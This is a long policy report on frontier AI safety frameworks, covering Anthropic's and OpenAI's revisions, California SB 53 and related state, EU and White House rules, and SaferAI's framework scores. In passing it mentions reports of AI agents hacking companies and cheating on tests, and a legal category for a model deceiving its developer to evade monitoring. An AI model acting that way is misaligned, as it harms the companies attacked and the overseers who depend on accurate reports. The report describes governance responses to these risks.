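Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argue that a company that abandons its promises leaves people no reason to trust its new ones. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is against the company's interests, because a company doesn't need a promise to do what it already wants to do. Anthropic gave up its general promise as its models were approaching the levels at which keeping it might have badly hurt the company. The revision procedure doesn't prevent Anthropic from giving up the promises in version 3.0 too.

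Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, so it broke no rule when it made the change. But employees, customers and officials may have relied on the promise, and Anthropic wanted it to influence other companies. If readers should have given the promise little weight because Anthropic could withdraw it, they should be equally cautious about the roadmap and the conditional delays.

Anthropic's own evidence also supports the critics on one point, which is that a firm requirement seems to have changed what the company did. Anthropic says that the old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers against weapons misuse, and that the ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost. The roadmap is meant to exert similar pressure, but staff may feel less of it when they know that Anthropic can move or retire a goal than when they know that a launch depends on it. The roadmap's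 first year does not settle the matter, because Anthropic finished its jailbreak-finding goal almost three months early but delayed or retired other goals.

In November, according to Techkoll, the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. They objected more to the race than to the wording of version 3.0, but the two are related because the new policy gives Anthropic more freedom to keep developing AI while its competitors do.

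GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, accepts part of each argument. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. It values the transparency of the roadmap and risk reports, but notes that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It worries most that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything comparable.

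So far, there is little sign of other companies copying the more useful half of Anthropic's rewrite, the regular risk reports and the roadmap. OpenAI has published no equivalent of either. xAI dropped its numerical limits four months after the rewrite, though nothing shows that one led to the other.

Anthropic has since held back some models without being bound by its old promise. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security measures keep up. This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down when no rule forces it to. But the pause does not replace a binding rule, because Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary, and a company can end a voluntary pause when it chooses.

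### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Constantin described this as a rewrite and reported that OpenAI thought the document no longer suited the systems it was building. The two reasons for the change were Astra's possible Critical rating and the break-in at Hugging Face.

The break-in exposed a weakness that stricter release rules would not have fixed, because the model involved was unreleased. OpenAI had not been monitoring it, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. If a framework applies stronger safeguards only to models the company considers dangerous, an underestimate can leave a dangerous model without them.

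OpenAI said the new framework would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. It would also take more account of the environments where models operate, and OpenAI intended to involve outside organisations as the approach developed. OpenAI gave no publication date or draft wording.

A dispute about staffing had begun a day earlier. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Staffing matters because a company can change how many people carry out its framework without changing the framework's text.

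OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In September, it still used the April 2025 document to rate Astra as Critical. In November, it described how it currently contains, tests and monitors models, but in a post rather than a new edition of the framework.

Many of OpenAI's firmest recent rules therefore exist only in posts. These include the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm and the requirement to monitor all reinforcement learning on its more capable models. OpenAI has not said whether the new framework will make those rules permanent, set a measurable standard for Critical models, or keep the clause that allows weaker safeguards when a competitor has been careless.

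## What do laws and government agreements add?

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and in August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The US federal government has no such law and relies on voluntary agreements. The most prominent is an accord that President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September.

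### What SB 53 requires

Under *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

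Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must publish basic information about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties section covers only large developers, so a start-up with a very capable model and little revenue could break these rules without being fined under it.

A large developer must publish a framework, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

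- drawing on national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders
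- identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

California's SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets companies set the standards. For example, a framework has to discuss outside assessors, but the law does not require a company to hire any. The company also sets its own capability thresholds, and the law does not forbid it to release a model that has crossed one.

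Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The 30-day changelog that OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework matches this legal duty.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years.

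Some documents go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. California's public records law does not apply to these summaries, so outsiders cannot request them.

**Incident reports.** A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical incident:

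- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

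These definitions are narrow. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and did $10 million of damage, without hurting anyone or deceiving its own developer, none of the four would clearly apply, because the damage is far below the law's $1 billion bar for catastrophic risk. A thief could also copy a model's weights without triggering a report, as long as the theft led to no injury. The public will learn about incidents mainly from an annual report of anonymised, combined figures, which the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 1 January 2027.

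**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. It also may not retaliate against them for doing so. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer with no responsibility for such risks is not covered by these protections and must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

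**Fines.** Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The violations are failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the company's own framework. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a safeguard that stays switched off for three months could count as one violation or many. For a company just at the revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.2% of annual revenue.

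### What New York, Illinois and the EU do differently

The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. The three state laws have some political momentum. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lead sponsors from three states responded to reports of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests, which they called a "warning shot".

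| Rules | Who and when | What they add to SB 53 or do differently |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; a dedicated oversight office in the state's financial regulator; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Takes a similar approach, so developers face comparable duties in a third state |
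| EU Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Covers harmful manipulation; asks for measurable risk tiers, outside evaluation in most cases and a safety report on each model for the EU's AI Office; sets incident deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU rules would cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but SB 53 would not. A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, but it must still obey the underlying law, the AI Act, and show in some other way that it does.

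The AI Act itself requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can therefore examine both whether a company followed its own document and whether it dealt with a risk adequately. Since August it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

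The public may see less under the Code than under SB 53. Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but they need only publish summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under SB 53, the published framework is the one the company must follow.

The Code has also led OpenAI to commit to deciding at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, a schedule that SB 53 does not require. OpenAI can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. OpenAI also promises to write and carry out a corrective plan if it finds that it has departed from the Code.

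### Does the law reward vague promises?

SB 53 gives legal force to whatever a company writes in its framework. One objection is that a company can avoid breaking its promises by making them vague.

If OpenAI copied its 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm after a security alert into its Californian framework as a firm requirement, a 40-minute delay could cost it up to $1 million. In the framework, OpenAI currently says only that response teams act to contain incidents "if necessary", so a team that took two days could still argue that it had complied. Any lawyer trying to reduce the company's legal exposure would prefer the current wording.

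Supporters of the law can reply that a company has to address all ten subjects, even the awkward ones. The attorney general can also sue over a document that does not comply, and might argue that a framework with no identifiable thresholds fails to describe how the company defines them. xAI's June 2026 framework could test this argument, because it refers to risk tiers without listing any. It is still unclear how much detail California will demand in frameworks. *Trust but Verify* includes this among the choices the state has to make in implementing the law.

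Disclosure requirements give companies another reason to be specific. When a company releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results, which lets outsiders compare a vague framework with the company's work. It must also publicly justify any material change to the framework, so it cannot quietly delete a firm promise. This rule does more to stop companies weakening old promises than to make them add new ones, because a company that never wrote down a 30-minute limit has no change to justify.

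The fine is probably too small to explain much by itself. A leading developer could easily afford $1 million, though a court ruling that it had broken its own safety rules might do more damage to its reputation and help people who wanted to sue it. The low limit also makes the law a weak deterrent to a company that stands to earn hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing a model early. Larger fines would deter more, but unless the state also set minimum standards, they would give companies more reason to word their safety rules cautiously.

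### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU Code. It leaves the older Preparedness Framework voluntary. Having two documents let OpenAI avoid choosing between vague and ambitious wording in a single one.

OpenAI makes firmer promises in its older, voluntary document than in its compliance document. Only the voluntary document has a rule on halting development at the Critical level. It also lists security requirements, where the compliance document gives only examples of security measures. The compliance document says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, which is enough to address the subject but gives the state almost nothing to enforce.

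OpenAI's document also describes its coverage of internal use more narrowly than the statute does. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's document applies its processes to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, but it covers internal models only for the oversight risk that the statute gives as an example.

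OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework. It can also propose changes to the compliance document, but OpenAI's legal department oversees that process and determines which updates the company needs to make. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States. An Irish subsidiary is responsible in the EU, where the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk.

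The timing is consistent with the theory that legal liability encourages caution. OpenAI wrote the firmer document in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, and the vaguer one after the law took effect. But there are other explanations. The compliance document has to fit two legal systems, and OpenAI would find it harder to keep revising its own policy if every change had legal consequences.

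Even when a company keeps the documents separate, the law still partly covers the voluntary one. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, wherever the company makes them. OpenAI could be fined for saying that it was following a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company that openly abandoned a voluntary safeguard would not be misleading anyone.

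The attorney general could also argue that parts of the voluntary Preparedness Framework belong to OpenAI's legal compliance document. OpenAI says that the two together describe its practices, and the compliance document refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI makes release decisions. If a court accepted that argument, OpenAI would have less reason to keep its firmest promises in the voluntary framework, but it would also have a reason to remove the reference to the appendix.

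### The White House accord

Federal officials have pursued similar goals through agreements with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that a White House meeting in August had produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The administration did not publish the framework, so outsiders had no text to judge the companies against.

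The September accord is public and only a page long. Some sources call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and others call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI.

Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. No Chinese or European developer signed either. Zuckerberg had suggested the idea and circulated a draft beforehand, so one of the companies covered by the accord largely wrote its terms.

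The signatories committed to introducing internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, making an internal team responsible for monitoring safety, having an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and setting up a board committee to review the reports. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

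Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. At first it had no deadlines either. The administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, agreed the following dates with the six companies on 3 December:

| Commitment | Deadline |
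|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal monitoring team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By early January, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and any that cannot will have missed the deadline. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are internal, and the board meeting is only a goal.

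Opinion on the accord was divided. Rugaber and colleagues quoted Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

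The accord and SB 53 could reinforce each other. The accord calls for companies to hire an auditor but has no penalty if they fail to. SB 53 does not require an auditor, but it does require companies to comply with their own frameworks, so if a signatory wrote its audit commitment into its Californian framework, the state could fine it for breaking that commitment. The commitment would fit there because the law already requires the framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company that left its auditor out of the framework would avoid legal responsibility for a promise it had made at the White House.

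### Stronger rules or lighter ones

California may soon set some of the standards itself. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, announced recommendations from a state agency and a group of outside experts. The recommendations include baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incident and maintain verified plans for shutting down a model. Under the recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

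These proposals would give companies much less reason to make vague promises, because they could not meet a state standard by softening their wording. The proposals are only recommendations, though, and the state does not yet have these powers. Governor Gavin Newsom has already signed two narrower laws that could help carry them out, since a rule requiring outside verification would achieve little without enough competent auditors. SB 813 establishes a system for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

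*Trust but Verify*, led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, is more cautious. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is one way of dealing with this. Companies design their own practices and disclose evidence about them, and the state checks their claims and learns what later laws should require. The report still recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and respond to AI that fully automates AI research.

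Several contributors have since taken jobs with organisations that have a stake in the subject. One member of the writing group now works for Anthropic and another for California's Office of Emergency Services, while a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The report credits their contributions under their earlier positions.

The evidence dilemma is also one of the better arguments for lighter rules. A detailed standard from 2024 might have required the quick biology tests that Anthropic later found it could not interpret, and companies might have spent time passing those tests while more important risks appeared elsewhere. Voluntary agreements are easier to change. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomed the White House accord as "in many ways a positive step" towards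 self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions open.

Londoño did not welcome every voluntary scheme. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, he criticised the unpublished August framework because the White House seemed to have overlooked the basic question of what a regulation should achieve. This is a fair objection even for someone who wants much stronger rules, because people outside the government and the companies cannot tell whether a test has worked unless they know what it is for.

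Companies also have a practical reason to want fewer sets of rules. California, New York and Illinois now have overlapping laws, and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents differs from California's 15 days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a frontier developer's June proposal to write the three states' rules into federal law and then override the state versions. The proposal would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, a stronger role in testing models.

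A federal law of this kind could extend the existing duties nationwide. It could also stop California from adopting its tougher November proposals, depending on how much state law it overrode. SB 53 already does not apply where it conflicts with federal law or with the terms of a developer's federal contract. The accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn their four steps into law over time. But Congress is deadlocked, according to Duball, and Trump still opposes federal legislation.

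## How do the frameworks compare with risk management in other industries?

Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees on risk and internal auditors. AI companies face newer dangers that are harder to measure, but they could borrow some of the same methods. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from such industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere's framework to 34% for Anthropic's.

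The researchers carried out the study for SaferAI, which has rated AI companies since 2024. Its first ratings used a five-point scale, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, by SaferAI's researchers, reported that every company was far from the four points required for "strong" risk management. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) also compares the frameworks with risk management standards, and recommends what future standards for frontier AI should contain.

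### Pairing a risk with a safeguard

In the approach SaferAI favours, a company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. One example in the study is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the company needs two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator tracks how dangerous the situation is, usually through a model's score on a test of a harmful ability. A key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work, for example through the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed.

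The company then sets the two levels together. Suppose it estimates that a model with a certain score on hacking tests would have a 5% chance per year of causing that much damage without safeguards. To bring the chance below 1%, the safeguards would have to stop more than four-fifths of dangerous attempts, assuming the risk falls in proportion. The company could promise that if a model reaches that score, its safeguards will stop at least 90% of such attempts, which leaves some margin for error. If it could not meet that standard, it would pause development.

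This is a stricter kind of if-then commitment. Most frameworks name a dangerous ability and some safeguards, but they do not set a measurable standard for the safeguards or explain why meeting it would make the risk acceptable.

### How the scoring works

The criteria cover four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. For each criterion, the researchers gave a company 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. They gave less credit for "may" than for "will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions and another did it for governance. Two others checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers gave the twelve companies 780 scores in total and published their reasons for each one.

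One criterion is whether a company has described its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every danger it covers. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. They gave xAI 50% because it defined catastrophic misuse numerically but set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it and explicitly set no criteria for accepting misalignment risk.

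This criterion makes up about 2.3% of the total score, so it added roughly 1.7 percentage points to Meta's result and 0.2 to Google DeepMind's. That difference of roughly 1.5 points is bigger than the gap between their final scores, 21% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind. If the researchers had given Meta a lower score on this criterion, Google DeepMind might have ranked above it.

### The results

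| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
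| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

These are the revised figures. In the first version of the study, Anthropic scored 35% and the combined best practices scored 52%.

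The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best available practice on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices. Some of the best practices come from companies that do not build the most capable models. Amazon gives the most detailed account of its security, G42 has a management committee for AI risk, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may find it easier to make ambitious promises when it is under less pressure to carry them out.

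SaferAI's scores look much worse than METR's count of common elements because METR recorded only whether a framework covers a subject, while SaferAI graded how fully and firmly each company deals with it. For example, most of the frameworks include conditions for halting development, but no company scored above 50% for its halting policy.

### Where the frameworks are weakest

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on searching for kinds of risk they hadn't already identified, and none scored above 10%. A company could do this before release through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model's abilities without working from a list of expected problems. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The current version does not include that promise.

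No company stated a risk tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with the probability it would accept. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether a company's safeguards are strong enough even by its own standards. Companies also scored almost nothing for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable, although the public would bear much of that risk.

**Loss of control.** The median score for what the researchers call assurance processes was 6%. These processes are meant to provide positive evidence that a model will not cause harm even if it is capable of doing so. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, largely because it described what such evidence should show.

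Eight companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the researchers could not tell whether that person is supposed to make decisions or challenge them. Other industries often separate these jobs so that nobody judges their own decisions.

Seven companies scored zero for having internal auditors check how they manage AI risk. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to independent internal audit. However, it does not specify whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff followed the procedures.

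These gaps have different causes. In governance, combining the best existing practices would give a score of 75%, far above the median of 20%, so companies could improve by adopting arrangements that already exist, such as an internal auditor. In risk analysis, even the best practices reach only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

### Promises that became weaker

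xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording.

In February 2025, xAI promised to have an external red team test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases with a statement that it "may" do so.

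Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with 2020 to 2024, as an example of what would cross one of its thresholds. In September 2025 it replaced that figure with a substantial acceleration from historical rates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils that could review its plans with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

These changes do not prove that either company became less careful. A company may drop a number because it was badly chosen, or stop publicly describing a good internal practice that it still follows. Stelling and colleagues object mainly to the lack of an explanation. They contrast these revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in which Anthropic removed a more important promise but publicly explained why in detail.

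### A second set of grades

SaferAI scored the frameworks available in October 2025, and several companies have replaced theirs since. The Future of Life Institute graded newer versions for its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The table compares the five companies that both organisations assessed.

| Company | Version SaferAI scored | SaferAI score | Version the institute graded | Grade for framework | Latest version |
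|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025 | 34% | 3.2, April 2026, with the compliance framework | B- | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | 33% | Same | C+ | Same; rewrite announced |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | 20% | 3.1, April 2026 | C | 3.1 |
| Meta | First framework, 2025 | 21% | First framework and version 2, April 2026 | C- | Version 2 |
| xAI | August 2025 | 16% | Same | D | June 2026 |

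Of these five SaferAI scores, only OpenAI's still describes a company's current voluntary framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the study has no scores for the newer frameworks. Anthropic's current framework would probably score lower on halting development, where the company got 50% for a promise it has since withdrawn, but it might gain marks for its risk reports.

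The institute's method relies more on expert opinion. Its index has 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Seven outside experts received the evidence, including five companies' survey answers. Each expert gave A to F grades in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

The two assessments are not fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and some of the evidence SaferAI had collected, although the institute's own experts chose the grades. It is therefore unsurprising that both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among these five.

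SaferAI and the institute disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead for its detailed threat scenarios and its plans for monitoring released models, and it marked Google DeepMind down for optional wording. The institute's experts also praised Meta's threat scenarios, but they criticised its coverage of chemical and biological risks and the board's lack of power over releases. They gave Google DeepMind credit for linking its thresholds to RAND's security levels. SaferAI and the institute also read different versions of the frameworks, so it's impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from their methods.

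The institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for frameworks even though neither has published one. They received some credit for signing general commitments and having safety teams. SaferAI left out companies without a framework, so its scores more directly measure what the documents contain.

The Future of Life Institute concluded that companies were publishing fuller frameworks with "weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The experts objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes. One expert complained that Meta does not disclose its thresholds, which is only partly fair because Meta does publish the score on simple hacking challenges at which it runs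 harder tests.

The experts also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on earlier commitments to pause, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry.

The leaders' overall scores, which cover all six areas, have barely changed since the Future of Life Institute's previous edition in December 2025. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66 and OpenAI from 2.31 to 2.28. Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65. These overall scores are a poor guide to the quality of a framework. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

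### What the scores can and cannot measure

A company could manage risk well and write little about it, or publish impressive promises and ignore them. Stelling and colleagues accept this but say they chose practices that companies ought to make public. On their view, a low score means that the document, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair reason to give a document a low score, but it does not show which company is safest. The researchers also suggest that closing the gap between the median and the best practices could make AI substantially safer, but they say this assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk, which they leave for future research to test.

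The weights are also a matter of judgement. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, but nobody has shown that governance matters exactly as much as safeguards. Without governance, the other three dimensions would average about 33% for OpenAI and 29% for Anthropic, so the two would swap places, and G42 would fall from third to fifth. No choice of weights could bring a company's total to 50%, because no company reached 50% in any dimension. The researchers published every score and their reasons, so readers who disagree can calculate their own totals.

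Nuclear power and aviation may not be the right examples for AI developers to follow. Those industries built up their standards over decades, often by learning from accidents. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails because they have records of many similar parts. There is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics, and a model's abilities can change with each new version. A company forced to state a probability might make a guess and then treat it as a measurement.

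Stelling and colleagues reply that they deliberately set an aspirational standard, to show how far AI companies are from what is normal in a high-risk industry. They also argue that AI may need more caution in advance, because some disasters could be global and irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from the first one. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't make the probabilities easier to estimate, so the objection is much stronger against numerical risk tolerances than against risk officers and auditors, whose work doesn't depend on precise forecasts.

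Frameworks can also serve different purposes. Flexible wording may help a company correct mistakes if it uses its framework mainly to learn how to manage a new kind of risk. But that flexibility is a serious weakness if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to the document. The researchers do not choose between these purposes, but they think current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability. California's SB 53 relies on frameworks for accountability, since it lets the state fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks.

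Companies may also score highly because of good paperwork. A company could earn marks for promising an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge their method cannot detect. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Even if they scored it fairly, people who know the criteria can more easily write a document that meets them. Amazon received the highest mark for security measures, 74%, partly because it devoted nearly three pages to them and named its encryption standards. That mark does not show whether the measures would prevent theft.

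## Have companies done what their frameworks say?

AI companies have kept some of their safety promises and clearly broken a few others. In the most serious disputes of 2026, the promises were worded too loosely for outsiders to tell whether the company had broken them.

### What became of the 2023 White House commitments

Some of the most systematic evidence concerns an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could do.

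In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

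The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% across three indicators. Eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

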